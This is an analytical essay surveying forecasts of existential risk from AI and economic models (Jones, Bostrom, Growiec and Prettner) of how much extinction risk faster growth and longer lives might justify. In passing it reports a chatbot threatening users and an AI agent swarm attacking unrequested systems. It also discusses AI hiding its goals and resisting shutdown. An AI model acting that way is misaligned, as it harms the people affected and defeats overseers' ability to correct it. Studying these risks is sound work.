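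Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a smaller study of the source of the disagreement, in which 22 people spent weeks examining each other's reasons. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the sceptics put it at 0.12 per cent. Neither side moved much. But when they were asked about the next thousand years and a wider set of harms, including a large fall in population or very low well-being, the sceptics' median was 30 per cent and the worried group's was 40 per cent. So a good part of the dispute seems to be about how soon AI could do such damage.

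By 2025 the organisers could check 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both superforecasters and experts had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given only a 2.3 per cent chance, and experts 8.6 per cent, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, which it did. These results count against low estimates of AI risk that depended on slow progress. They don't show that the more worried forecasters were right, because the two groups were about equally accurate across all the questions, and people's accuracy had no clear relationship to how much long-term risk they saw.

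Estimates of the risk "by 2100" also understate the risk of launching a superintelligence, because they include the chance that nobody builds one. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1 per cent chance of extinction from superintelligence by 2100, but only a 25 per cent chance that superintelligence arrives by then. That would imply a 4 per cent risk if somebody does build it, which is the figure to compare with a risk cutoff.

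### The good outcomes in the largest survey

In October 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had recently published at leading AI venues for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). They told respondents to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to divide 100 per cent among five long-run results for humanity. These included good outcomes, though news reports about surveys of AI researchers usually quote only the chance of extinction. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* gives all the answers.

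| Long-run effect on humanity | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely good, such as a rapid rise in human well-being | 10% | 23% |
| More good than bad | 25% | 29% |
| Roughly neutral | 20% | 21% |
| More bad than good | 15% | 18% |
| Extremely bad, such as human extinction | 5% | 9% |

On average, respondents thought an extremely good result was about two and a half times as likely as an extremely bad one. About 68 per cent thought good results more likely than bad ones overall. Nearly half of these optimists still gave the extremely bad result at least a 5 per cent chance, and 59 per cent of the pessimists gave the extremely good result at least that much.

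The survey doesn't measure how large the gains would be. One respondent might count the end of a few diseases as "extremely good", while another is imagining a future worth ten times as much as the one we would otherwise have. In the simple model from the first section, they would have very different risk cutoffs even if they gave identical answers.

In a similar 2016 survey, reported in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), researchers gave an extremely good outcome a median probability of 20 per cent, twice the 2023 figure. The median for an extremely bad outcome was already 5 per cent.

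### Forecasts from 2026

The newest detailed forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a group of experts, superforecasters and members of the public whom the Forecasting Research Institute surveys regularly. The institute asked them about AI's dangers in mid-2026 and about its benefits a month later. Panellists compared a world where AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant with one where it matches or beats the best humans at mental and physical work. The figures below are the experts' medians, from the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) and *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*.

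| Forecast | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people, by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| The same, by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| AI's share of all such catastrophic risk | About 30% | 67% |
| Yearly deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 | 1.65 million | 500,000 |
| US life expectancy in 2100 | 85 years | 95 years |

Rapid progress increases both the danger and the benefits, but the panel expects much smaller benefits than Amodei does. He expects lifespans of about 150 years within a decade or so of powerful AI, while the panel expects 95 years by 2100 from AI that is about as capable. The panel also expects global life satisfaction to be barely higher in 2040, however fast AI advances. Anyone who combines the panel's 10 per cent risk with Amodei's benefits has to explain why they accept the panel's forecast of the risk but not its forecast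 of the benefits.

The panel also considered bad outcomes other than mass death. Assuming rapid progress, the median expert gave about a 25 per cent chance that two of the eight largest democracies would become authoritarian by 2040. This is the panel's closest estimate to a probability of permanent rule by a few, though most authoritarian governments so far have eventually fallen.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), 57.5 per cent of experts and 69.8 per cent of superforecasters expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years.

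### The case for near-certain disaster

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that disaster is close to certain if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods. Companies train an AI by adjusting billions of numbers until it behaves well, rather than by writing in its goals, and nobody knows what goals this produces. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, yet humans invented contraception. An AI trained to be helpful might likewise end up with a goal nobody intended, which it could further by using resources that people need to live. If it were far more intelligent than its makers, they couldn't stop it or try again.

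The main reply is that AI companies have much more control over training than evolution had over humans. They can look for bad behaviour, retrain a model that shows it and learn from each generation before building the next. Will MacAskill accepts that the risk of takeover is high but puts it between 1 and 40 per cent. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that tests on an AI too weak to seize power can't show what a stronger one will do once it can. This is a serious reason to distrust the tests, but it doesn't make it certain that the stronger AI will be hostile, so their argument supports a high probability of disaster better than near-certainty.

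### The case for low risk

Optimists point out that several things would all have to go wrong. *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies* estimates the chance that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone by multiplying five numbers:

- a 90 per cent chance that someone builds superintelligent agents
- a 30 per cent chance that ordinary training fails to align them
- a 30 per cent chance that further alignment research fails too
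- a 40 per cent chance that no early disaster frightens people into stopping in time
- an 80 per cent chance that the AI is then able to defeat humanity

The result is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or about 2.6 per cent. The weak point of this estimate is that the safeguards could fail together. If an AI learns to hide its goals, for instance, ordinary training will seem to have worked, researchers will have less to study, and there may be no early disaster. Raising the chance of failure to 60 per cent for each of the three safeguards brings the result to about 16 per cent. The essay also gives a separate chance of about 8 per cent that people use AI to cause extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways. Added to the original 2.6 per cent, this brings its total for AI close to Ord's 1 in 10.

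Some experts give even lower estimates. The AI pioneer Yann LeCun puts the risk at effectively zero, mainly because he expects engineers to design AI systems to obey people and to improve them gradually, as they did jet engines. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, found that many knew little about the arguments for concern. Only 21 per cent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that an AI with almost any goal would have a reason to gain power and avoid being switched off. The least worried experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. That makes their confidence less persuasive, though people who already fear AI are more likely to read about its dangers.

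### What current AI systems show

Evidence from existing AI systems bears on both arguments but is hard to interpret. In 2023 Microsoft released a chatbot that threatened some of its users, including a journalist who had written a negative story about it. Ord thinks the system was imitating a vengeful character rather than actually seeking revenge. Microsoft managed to reduce the behaviour, which optimists can take as a sign that companies can correct a misaligned system after releasing it, though the correction was easier because the system was weak and its misbehaviour was obvious.

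In September 2026, Amodei called for a slowdown, partly in response to a swarm of AI agents that had attacked computer systems nobody had asked it to attack. An AI doesn't need a secret goal to do this sort of harm. Suppose testers ask an AI to break into a simulated network but connect it to a real one by mistake. If the AI noticed the mistake and carried on anyway, it would be reckless rather than hostile, so this wouldn't be a small version of the disaster that Yudkowsky and Soares predict. But the same recklessness in a much more capable system could do enormous harm.

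The optimists' case also relies on people noticing problems in time, which is harder if nobody can tell why an AI acts as it does. In a 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, only 20 per cent of researchers thought it more likely than not that users in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for a typical leading system's choices.

People who work on these dangers disagree about how well alignment is going. In short papers for a 2026 meeting on existential risk, some argued that alignment could be solvable and that developers had already greatly reduced the worrying behaviour of recent models. Others thought current models were misaligned in ways that would threaten humanity's survival if the models were more capable.

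### Why the numbers are weak

Nobody has ever launched a superintelligence, so there is no record of outcomes from which to calculate a base rate. But humans have survived natural risks for about 3,000 centuries. If those risks had posed a 1 per cent chance of extinction in each century, the chance of lasting this long would have been less than one in a trillion. The bottom rows of Ord's table are therefore based on much better evidence than the top ones.

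Answers also depend heavily on who gives them. The audience at a public event on AI risk at Harvard gave a median of about 50 per cent for extinction or severe disempowerment, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The median for a similar question in the 2023 survey of researchers was 5 per cent. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers from organisations that work on existential risk gave answers ranging from 5 to 95 per cent, with a median of 25 per cent. People who think AI is harmless rarely attend such events or choose such careers. Only 15 per cent of the researchers invited to the 2023 survey took part, although Grace and colleagues found that most groups responded at similar rates.

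Small changes in wording can change estimates even more. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers for the probability that future AI advances would cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, and the median was 5 per cent. They asked others for the probability that this would happen because humans couldn't control advanced AI, and the median was 10 per cent. The second event is one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more likely. Grace and colleagues also cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of the risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the question was asked. Their answers were far lower when they first saw examples of the odds of other unlikely events.

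Even the organisations that run the surveys can misread the answers. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported a 23 per cent chance of rapid AI progress by 2030, but it had asked what share of the panel would later say that such progress had happened. It corrected the report after readers objected, according to a discussion of the institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025).

### What the estimates can still support

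The ranking of the threats is more reliable than the probability estimates. Ord, the tournament's experts and its superforecasters disagree widely about how large the risk from AI is, but all of them think AI is more likely to end humanity than nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. They could share a mistake, since many of them have read the same arguments. Still, most of the superforecasters thought the risk from AI was exaggerated, so they had no obvious reason to rank it above the other two.

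Whether the estimates are good enough to act on depends on the risk cutoff. Someone with a cutoff of 0.1 per cent, like the one for mirror life, should refuse to build superintelligence even on the sceptics' estimate of 0.12 per cent, while someone with a cutoff of 90 per cent should go ahead unless Yudkowsky and Soares are right. If the cutoff is between about 1 and 50 per cent, informed people give estimates both above and below it, so no survey can settle whether to build superintelligence.

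## How much extinction risk would faster growth and longer lives justify?

In the best-known economic model of this question, an economic boom justifies accepting a 2 to 93 per cent chance of extinction, depending mainly on how quickly extra wealth loses its value. If the same AI also doubled the length of human life, even cautious people should accept about a one in four chance of extinction.

The model is by Charles Jones, a Stanford economist who studies long-run growth. According to notes on his talk to the Markus Academy (2023), he shares the view that huge potential benefits set AI apart from nuclear technology. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asked how much risk those benefits could justify. He doesn't treat the results as predictions or recommendations.

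### A machine that people can switch off

In Jones's first model, AI is a machine that people can run for some number of years and then switch off for good. Each year it runs, consumption per person grows at a rate g, and there is a probability δ that everyone dies. When the machine is off, the economy doesn't grow. To keep the math simple, Jones assumes that people choose the number of years in advance, face all the risk at once and, if they survive, enjoy the higher consumption from then on.

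Running the machine for one more year adds g to consumption but risks everything with probability δ. To compare the two, Jones needs the value of a year of life, v(c), measured in years of consumption at the current level c. It pays to continue as long as δ × v(c) is less than g, so people should stop when

v(c) = g/δ

Economists estimate the value of life from what people will pay to avoid small risks. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. That total is called the value of a statistical life, and American government agencies use about $10 million. Spread over the 40 years a 40-year-old might have left, it comes to $250,000 a year. Average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about six years of consumption.

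Jones supposes that AI raises growth to 10 per cent a year, five times the American average since 1870. He tries two levels of extinction risk, 1 and 2 per cent a year, which he calls "completely made up". At 2 per cent, the ratio of growth to risk, g/δ, is 5. People already value a year of life at more than five years of consumption, so they should never use the AI. At 1 per cent, g/δ is 10, so they should use it until they are rich enough to value a year of life at ten years of consumption.

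How long that takes depends on the curvature of utility, γ, which measures how fast extra consumption loses value. When a person's consumption doubles, the value of one more dollar falls to half its earlier level if γ is 1, a quarter if γ is 2 and an eighth if γ is 3. Economists call the case where γ is 1 log utility, because utility then rises with the logarithm of consumption.

| γ | Years of running the AI | Consumption multiplied by | Total chance of extinction |
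|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log utility) | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

With log utility, the value of a year of life rises from 6 to 10 only when the logarithm of consumption rises by 4, so consumption must grow by a factor of e⁴, or about 55. At 10 per cent growth this takes 40 years, and the chance of surviving them is e^(−0.4), or 67 per cent. With γ = 2, the value of a year of life is 7c − 1, where c is consumption relative to today. It reaches 10 when c is 11/7, or about 1.57.

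In *AI and Economic Growth* (2025), a talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, Jones said he concluded from the first row that he doesn't have log utility, because he would never take a one-in-three chance of killing everyone.

The model also implies that poor people should accept more risk than rich people. With γ = 2, someone who consumes half the American average values a year of life at only 2.5 years of consumption, and should switch the machine on if the risk is below 4 per cent a year. Someone who consumes twice the average should switch it on only if the risk is below about 0.8 per cent a year.

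### Why infinite wealth can be worth so little

Utility has an upper limit when γ is above 1, but not when utility is logarithmic. On Jones's scale, death is worth 0 and a year of life at today's average American consumption is worth 6. If γ is 2, no amount of consumption can make a year worth more than 7, which is a sixth more than the average American's year now. If γ is 3, the limit is 6.5, which is a twelfth more.

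Jones's second model uses this to find the risk cutoff for a singularity, in which consumption becomes infinite. People now make a single choice between using AI permanently and never using it. If they use it, they face a one-off chance of extinction at the start. If they don't, the economy keeps growing at its ordinary rate. The cutoff is

1/(1 + (γ − 1)v) × 1/(1 + (γ − 1)g₀/(ρ − b + m))

Here v is the value of a year of life today (6) and g₀ is growth without AI (2 per cent a year). The symbol ρ is the rate at which the chooser discounts future welfare, b is the birth rate and m is the death rate. Jones sets both ρ − b and m at 1 per cent, so ρ − b + m is 2 per cent.

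With γ = 2, the first fraction is 1/(1 + 6), or 1/7, which is the share of the ceiling that people today have not reached. The second is 1/(1 + 0.02/0.02), or 1/2, because ordinary growth would eventually deliver half the same gain. The cutoff is therefore 1/14, or 7.1 per cent.

The earlier formula, 1 − B/G, gives the same answer. The total value of all future years, with later ones discounted, is 325 for the ordinary future and 350 for the singularity, and 1 − 325/350 is 7.1 per cent. So for someone with γ = 2, infinite wealth makes the future less than 8 per cent better. The 90 per cent cutoff in the first section depended on a good future being worth ten times as much as the ordinary one.

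The table gives Jones's cutoffs for a singularity and for 10 per cent growth. The last two columns assume that AI also halves the death rate.

| γ | 10% growth | Singularity | 10% growth, half the deaths | Singularity, half the deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

If γ is 1 or less, the singularity is infinitely valuable and justifies any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this unappealing, and many economists assume a higher γ. *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, a blogger's extension of the model (harsimony, 2024), puts people's measured γ at around 1.5. The formula then gives 1/4 × 2/3, or about 17 per cent.

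Jones said in Stanford GSB's *What Point Do We Decide AI's Risks Outweigh Its Promise* (2024) that growth of 10 per cent a year would be "just as good as a singularity", because everyone would become as rich as Bill Gates. With γ = 2, growth at that rate provides about two-thirds of the singularity's gain. His more recent cutoffs for 10 per cent growth, from the San Francisco talk, are lower, at 2 per cent for γ = 2 and half a per cent for γ = 3.

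### Why longer lives count for so much more

In the model, halving the death rate from 1 to 0.5 per cent a year doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. For someone with γ = 3, this raises the singularity cutoff from 2.6 to 27 per cent.

Jones explains that longer life is "in the same units" as extinction risk. Someone who wants to stay alive cares only about the total risk of dying, whether it comes from cancer or AI, so a medical advance can directly offset the risk from AI. The model also treats a second century of life as just as good as the first, apart from discounting, whereas a second car adds less to a person's life than the first did.

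For cautious people, nearly all of the benefit comes from medicine. Even if extra wealth were worth nothing, halving the death rate would justify up to a 25 per cent risk of extinction, because it lowers ρ − b + m from 2 to 1.5 per cent and so makes the future a third more valuable. With γ = 2, infinite wealth would raise the acceptable risk by only five more percentage points.

But a doubling of lifespans is a very large assumption. The expert panel in the previous section expected rapid AI progress to lengthen American lives by only about 12 per cent by 2100. With that increase, Jones's model gives a singularity cutoff of about 12 per cent for γ = 2, slightly above Toby Ord's estimate of a 1-in-10 risk from AI. Without any medical gains, the cutoff is 7 per cent, which is below Ord's estimate but above the 5 per cent median in the 2023 survey of AI researchers.

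Jones also tries discounting the future much less. Without medical gains, the singularity cutoff for γ = 2 falls from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent, because extinction now destroys a more valuable future. If AI also halves the death rate, the cutoff rises to 91 per cent, because ρ − b + m falls from 0.55 per cent without AI to 0.05 per cent with it, which makes the future 11 times as valuable.

The 91 per cent figure depends on population growth. Jones holds the birth rate constant, so fewer deaths make the population grow permanently faster, and much of the benefit goes to additional people. In another example, the same number of people are born each year and AI doubles their lifespans. The highest acceptable risk is then 50 per cent, even with no discounting.

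### Which assumptions matter most?

In Jones's model, a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies is no worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of the population, because each person has the same chance of dying in both cases. But in the second case, the survivors can have children and rebuild. Jones acknowledges that many people would consider extinction worse, which would lower the cutoffs for acceptable risk.

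harsimony tried to include this by making the chooser averse to risks to the size of the population. In an example where AI doubles population growth from 1 to 2 per cent a year, the acceptable risk is 52 per cent without this aversion, 36 per cent with a mild form of it and 8 per cent with a stronger one. The middle figure is unreliable. It comes from setting today's population to 1 and valuing it by its logarithm, which is zero, so today's population counts for no more than extinction.

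The model gives death a value of zero, which is adequate if extinction is the only bad outcome. But if a failed attempt at superintelligence led to a future as bad as the ordinary future is good, worth −325 instead of 0, the singularity cutoff for γ = 2 would fall from 7.1 to 3.7 per cent.

**The ceiling.** Jones sets the ceiling using the value that people place on life today, but new inventions might raise it, a point the economist Philip Trammell has made about models of this kind. The richest person alive a thousand years ago couldn't buy antibiotics at any price. If superintelligence raised the ceiling by a tenth, from 7 to 7.7, the cutoff for γ = 2 would more than double, to about 16 per cent. A commenter on *Chad Jones paper modeling AI and x-risk vs growth*, a forum discussion, similarly doubted that wealth would lose its value in the same way for digital minds that can copy and modify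 themselves. The commenter also objected that the model leaves out the vast future that extinction would destroy. Counting that future would make the gamble worse.

In Jones's model, people know the probability of extinction before deciding whether to go ahead, but in reality nobody knows it. If people had to decide immediately, only the average of the risks they thought possible, weighted by likelihood, would matter. Someone who thought risks of 1 per cent and 19 per cent equally likely should act as if the risk were 10 per cent, and refuse if the highest acceptable risk was 7.1 per cent. But if a few years of research could show which figure was right, it might be better to wait and go ahead only if the risk was 1 per cent. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman found that it can be best to delay a powerful technology when some of its harm is irreversible.

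Jones points out that an AI powerful enough to transform the economy is also the kind most likely to be dangerous. So it would be a mistake to weigh the growth expected from a superintelligence against the risk expected from a better chatbot.

### A cutoff of one in 100,000

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, use a similar method but reach a far more cautious conclusion. They assume AI raises growth to 30 per cent a year and people discount the future at 3 per cent. The highest acceptable risk of immediate extinction is then 45 per cent with log utility, but about one in 100,000 with γ = 2.

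The second figure depends on a very high value of life. Growiec and Prettner set utility at zero when people consume just enough to survive, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that amount. With γ = 2, people would then have more than 99.99 per cent of the greatest possible utility, and a year of life would be worth about 47,000 years of consumption. Jones values it at 6 years of consumption. Using his value with Growiec and Prettner's growth and discount rates gives a cutoff of about 8 per cent.

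Their more useful addition is to consider extinction that comes later. An AI might have good goals when it takes control but resist correction when circumstances change, causing a disaster decades later. With log utility, people should accept certain extinction if it comes at least 42 years after the AI takes control, because the boom before then is worth so much and they discount the losses that follow. With γ = 2, the minimum is 379 years, though using Jones's value of life would reduce it to about 85.

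Another of their results can't be right. They report that people with γ = 2 would accept a 30 per cent risk of immediate extinction, followed by a 30 per cent risk of later extinction, if the later disaster were at least 1,785 years away. But the immediate risk alone is thousands of times their own cutoff, so no delay to the second disaster could make up for it.

### Would a pause be worth it?

Jones leaves out the safety research that a pause would allow. Houlden (2024) adds it to Jones's first model in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk': An Extension for EAs*. Houlden also assumes that the economy grows by 2 per cent a year while the AI is off, since growth would not stop without AI. For someone with nearly log utility, this growth assumption alone cuts the best length of time to run the AI from 37 to 15 years.

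Houlden then considered a six-month pause before people switch on an AI that brings 30 per cent growth. The pause lowers the yearly extinction risk from 1 per cent to either 0.95 or 0.9 per cent. It was worthwhile only for people with low curvature, and only if they discounted the future little or the pause achieved the larger reduction. Otherwise, people lost more from delayed growth than they gained in safety. In the best case, the pause made the future about 3 per cent more valuable.

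When people could choose the length of the pause, the original results included pauses of 5 and 13 years for people with low curvature but none for more cautious people. This was strange, because cautious people care less about the growth they would miss. In August 2025, Houlden reported that the code had mistakenly selected the best choice among similar options instead of the best overall. With the corrected code, some pause is worthwhile in cases where the original results had none, so the original results are not good evidence against a long pause.

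Houlden's model counts the growth that people miss while they wait, which Damon Binder's model does not. Neither model counts the deaths that better medicine might have prevented, which are central to Bostrom's 2026 models of life expectancy.

### How much should people spend to reduce the risk?

Jones later asked how much people should spend on making AI safer if they are going to develop it anyway. At $10 million per life, removing a 1 per cent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than annual US GDP per person. During the COVID pandemic, which had a death rate of about 0.3 per cent, the United States gave up about 4 per cent of its GDP. This reasoning doesn't depend on concern for future generations. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism’s Limited Role*, likewise argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis is enough to justify much more government spending on preventing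 catastrophes.

How much to spend also depends on how far spending reduces the risk. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, assumes a 1 per cent risk of extinction in ten years' time, at most half of which spending could remove. Spending a whole year's GDP would achieve half of that reduction, lowering the risk to 0.75 per cent. In the model, the best level of spending is 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for ten years, which would lower the risk to 0.67 per cent. When Jones ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions, the best level averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP but was zero in a third of them. Gilson (2026) reports Jones's conclusion that the United States should spend at least 1 per cent of its GDP, or more than $310 billion a year.

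These recommendations look too high for the risks that Jones assumes. Spending 15.8 per cent of GDP for ten years would cost each American about $136,000. It would lower the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million per life. The model seems to include the safety gained from ten years of spending but only one year of the cost. If it included all ten years of costs, the best level of spending in this example would be zero.

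The case for heavy spending is still strong if the risk is higher. In Jones's model, the optimal amount is 8.3 per cent of GDP for a risk of 0.5 per cent. With the full cost included, the same amount would be optimal for a risk of 5 per cent, the median estimate in the 2023 survey.

Jones's smaller proposal of $100 billion a year is much easier to defend. It would cost about $300 per American each year, or $3,000 over ten years. At $10 million per life, that is worth paying if it lowers the chance of extinction by 0.03 percentage points. He guesses that companies currently spend about $1 billion a year on AI safety, a hundredth as much. Jones suggests raising the money by taxing the chips used to train AI, perhaps at ten times their price. The tax would also slow AI development, leaving more time for safety research but delaying any cure for cancer.

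## Would people alive today gain if superintelligence were launched soon?

People alive today would probably live longer on average if superintelligence were launched soon, even at a fairly high risk of extinction, if it could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. But they would often gain more by waiting some years for it to become safer. Bostrom argued this in a February 2026 paper that counts only the interests of people who already exist. How long they should wait depends mainly on how fast safety research reduces the risk and how soon people would otherwise die.

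### Surgery or Russian roulette?

Several critics of AI development, including the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Roman Yampolskiy, have compared building superintelligence to Russian roulette. Someone who refuses to play Russian roulette goes on living, so there is no good reason to play, even if the risk is small. Bostrom thinks the comparison is misleading because people who refuse superintelligence will die anyway. Disease, ageing and other causes kill about 170,000 people a day.

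He prefers to compare humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering bypass surgery. The patient might die on the operating table, but has only months to live without the operation and could have many healthy years after it. It might be worth waiting for a more skilful surgeon, though the disease could kill the patient first.

This analogy makes the choice look more urgent than it is. The patient has months left, while the average person in Bostrom's models has 40 years, and someone with 40 years left would usually be wise to wait while the surgeons practise. A failed superintelligence could also kill everyone, including people who never agreed to the risk, whereas a failed operation kills only a patient who agreed to it.

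### Launching now or never

In Bostrom's simplest model, people must launch superintelligence immediately or never. Global life expectancy is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30, so he assumes people have 40 years left on average. After a successful launch, everyone would have the death rate of a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent a year. At that rate, people would still die in accidents, for example, but they would live another 1,400 years on average.

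If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, or when x is below 97 per cent. This is the earlier formula for the risk cutoff, 1 − B/G, with value measured in years of life.

The cutoff is much lower if the medical gains are smaller. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the cutoff would be 1 − 40/60, or one in three. Ten extra years, roughly what the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected for Americans by 2100, would give a cutoff of one in five.

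This model also treats every failure as immediate death. Bostrom notes that a misaligned superintelligence might leave many people alive, in which case people could accept an even higher chance of misalignment. But some readers of his paper's forum edition pointed out that some outcomes are worse than death, such as permanent servitude to whoever controls the AI. If failure meant 1,400 years as bad as the years after a success would be good, the cutoff would fall from 97 to 49 per cent.

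### How long should people wait?

People can also launch later, after safety research has reduced the risk. Let p be the risk if people launch now, and s the rate at which safety research reduces it. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch and m₁ the rate after a successful one. Survivors then live another 1/m₁ years on average after a successful launch.

Someone who waits one more year gains a year of ordinary life. The launch also becomes safer by about s × p, which is worth s × p/m₁ years. But there is a chance m₀ of dying during the wait and losing the (1 − p)/m₁ years that an immediate launch would have provided on average. The gains equal the losses when

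p = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + s)

People should wait until the risk falls to this level, then launch. In Bostrom's model, m₀ is 1/40 (2.5 per cent) a year and m₁ is 1/1,400. If the risk falls by 10 per cent a year, s (the equivalent continuous rate) is 0.105, and people should launch when the risk reaches 18.6 per cent. From a starting risk of 50 per cent, that takes 9.4 years.

| Yearly fall in AI risk | Risk at the best launch date | Wait from 20% risk | Wait from 50% risk | Wait from 80% risk |
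|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | None | None | None |
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The second column gives the highest risk at which people should launch, so if the starting risk is below it, they don't wait at all. These waiting times match Bostrom's table, except for a misprint in his. He gives a wait of 14.3 years for a starting risk of 95 per cent that falls by 1 per cent a year, but a reader who recalculated the table found that it should be 31.4 years.

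Waits are short when safety research is very fast, because people soon have most of its benefit, and when it is very slow, because waiting achieves little. Waits are longest when progress is fairly slow and the starting risk is high.

If launching superintelligence today carried a 50 per cent risk of killing everyone, and that risk fell by a tenth each year, an immediate launch would give people now alive an average of 700 more years of life. Waiting 9.4 years would give them about 910, even though about a fifth of them would die during the wait and the rest would then face a 19 per cent chance of being killed by the launch.

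If a successful launch ended death, Damon Binder's formula would apply, with the ordinary death rate in place of the yearly risk of extinction. Bostrom's death rate is 25 times the yearly extinction risk in Binder's main example, so people would launch at a risk of 19 per cent instead of about 1 per cent.

### How soon will people die?

A constant death rate of 2.5 per cent a year gives the right average remaining life of 40 years, but it puts too many of the deaths in the near future. The 170,000 deaths a day that Bostrom cites come to about 62 million a year, or 0.76 per cent of the world's 8.2 billion people. Most people alive today are young enough that their risk of dying will stay low for decades and be much higher after that.

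With a starting risk of 50 per cent and a death rate of 0.76 per cent, the formula gives a wait of 20 years and a launch risk of about 6 per cent. That wait is a little too long, because people's death rate would rise as they aged. The best wait is therefore between 9 and 20 years, and probably closer to 20, since death rates become high only in old age.

The length of life after a launch also matters, but mainly if it is much shorter than 1,400 years. If people gained just 20 years, the launch risk in the main example would fall from 18.6 to 6.4 per cent, and the wait from a starting risk of 50 per cent would be about 20 years. If they never died after the launch, the launch risk would rise only to 19.2 per cent. One forum reader called the 1,400-year figure arbitrary and argued that assuming a million years would favour an immediate launch in nearly every case. That is true in the now-or-never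 model if the chance of success is high enough, but the longer life makes little difference to the timing.

### Impatience, better lives and caution

Bostrom then adds three refinements. People may care less about years in the distant future, life after the launch may be better as well as longer, and each extra year may be worth less to someone who already expects many. The table adds these one at a time and shows the waits if the risk falls by 10 per cent a year.

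| Version of the model | Cutoff for launching now or never | Wait from 20% risk | Wait from 50% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 97% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| With future years discounted at 3% a year | 44% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| And life twice as good after the launch | 72% | None | 6.7 years |
| And diminishing value of life-years (γ = 0.26) | 61% | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

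Discounting makes the biggest difference to the cutoff. At 3 per cent a year, 1,400 more years of life are worth only about 33 years today, while the ordinary 40 years are worth 18. Because the longer life is then worth less than twice the ordinary one, people should refuse a one-in-two risk of extinction if they can never reduce that risk.

A better life after the launch makes people less willing to wait, but only up to a point. If the risk of catastrophe starts at 50 per cent, they would wait 4.1 years for a life ten times as good and still about 3.6 years for an infinitely good one, because they would want the best possible chance of living to see it.

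A higher discount rate lengthens the wait before launch if life afterwards is no better, but shortens it if life improves enough. If life becomes twice as good, for example, raising the rate from 1.5 to 5 per cent shortens the wait from 7.7 to 5.7 years, because impatient people want the better life sooner.

The last refinement accounts for risk aversion. Bostrom grants that few people would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining life or kill them immediately. He therefore assumes that additional life-years have diminishing value, with a curvature (γ) of 0.26, a typical figure in health economics. This γ applies to years of life, so it is not comparable with Charles Jones's values of 1 to 3, which apply to consumption.

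People with a γ of 0.26 would refuse the coin toss, but if they did not discount future years, they would still accept a 40 per cent chance of immediate death to double their remaining life. Many people would surely refuse that too. The studies used to estimate γ asked about ordinary lifespans, so they are weak evidence of how people would value a thousand extra years.

### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

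The simpler model assumes that risk falls at a steady rate and that people can launch superintelligence whenever they like. Bostrom's more detailed model separates the time before anyone has a system capable of artificial general intelligence (AGI) from a deliberate pause before releasing that system widely. He expects safety research to go fastest at the start of the pause.

Before the system exists, researchers can study only its weaker predecessors and don't know exactly how the final one will work. Once they have it, they can run it in a closed environment, look for ways it fails, increase its abilities slowly and use it to help with the research. They would soon solve the easiest problems, and progress would then slow down again.

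Bostrom assigns numbers to this pattern. Risk falls at 70 per cent a year for about four months, then 25 per cent for one year, 5 or 10 per cent for five years, and 2 per cent after that. It therefore falls by almost half in the first 16 months. Over the next five years, at 5 per cent a year, the remaining risk falls by less than a quarter.

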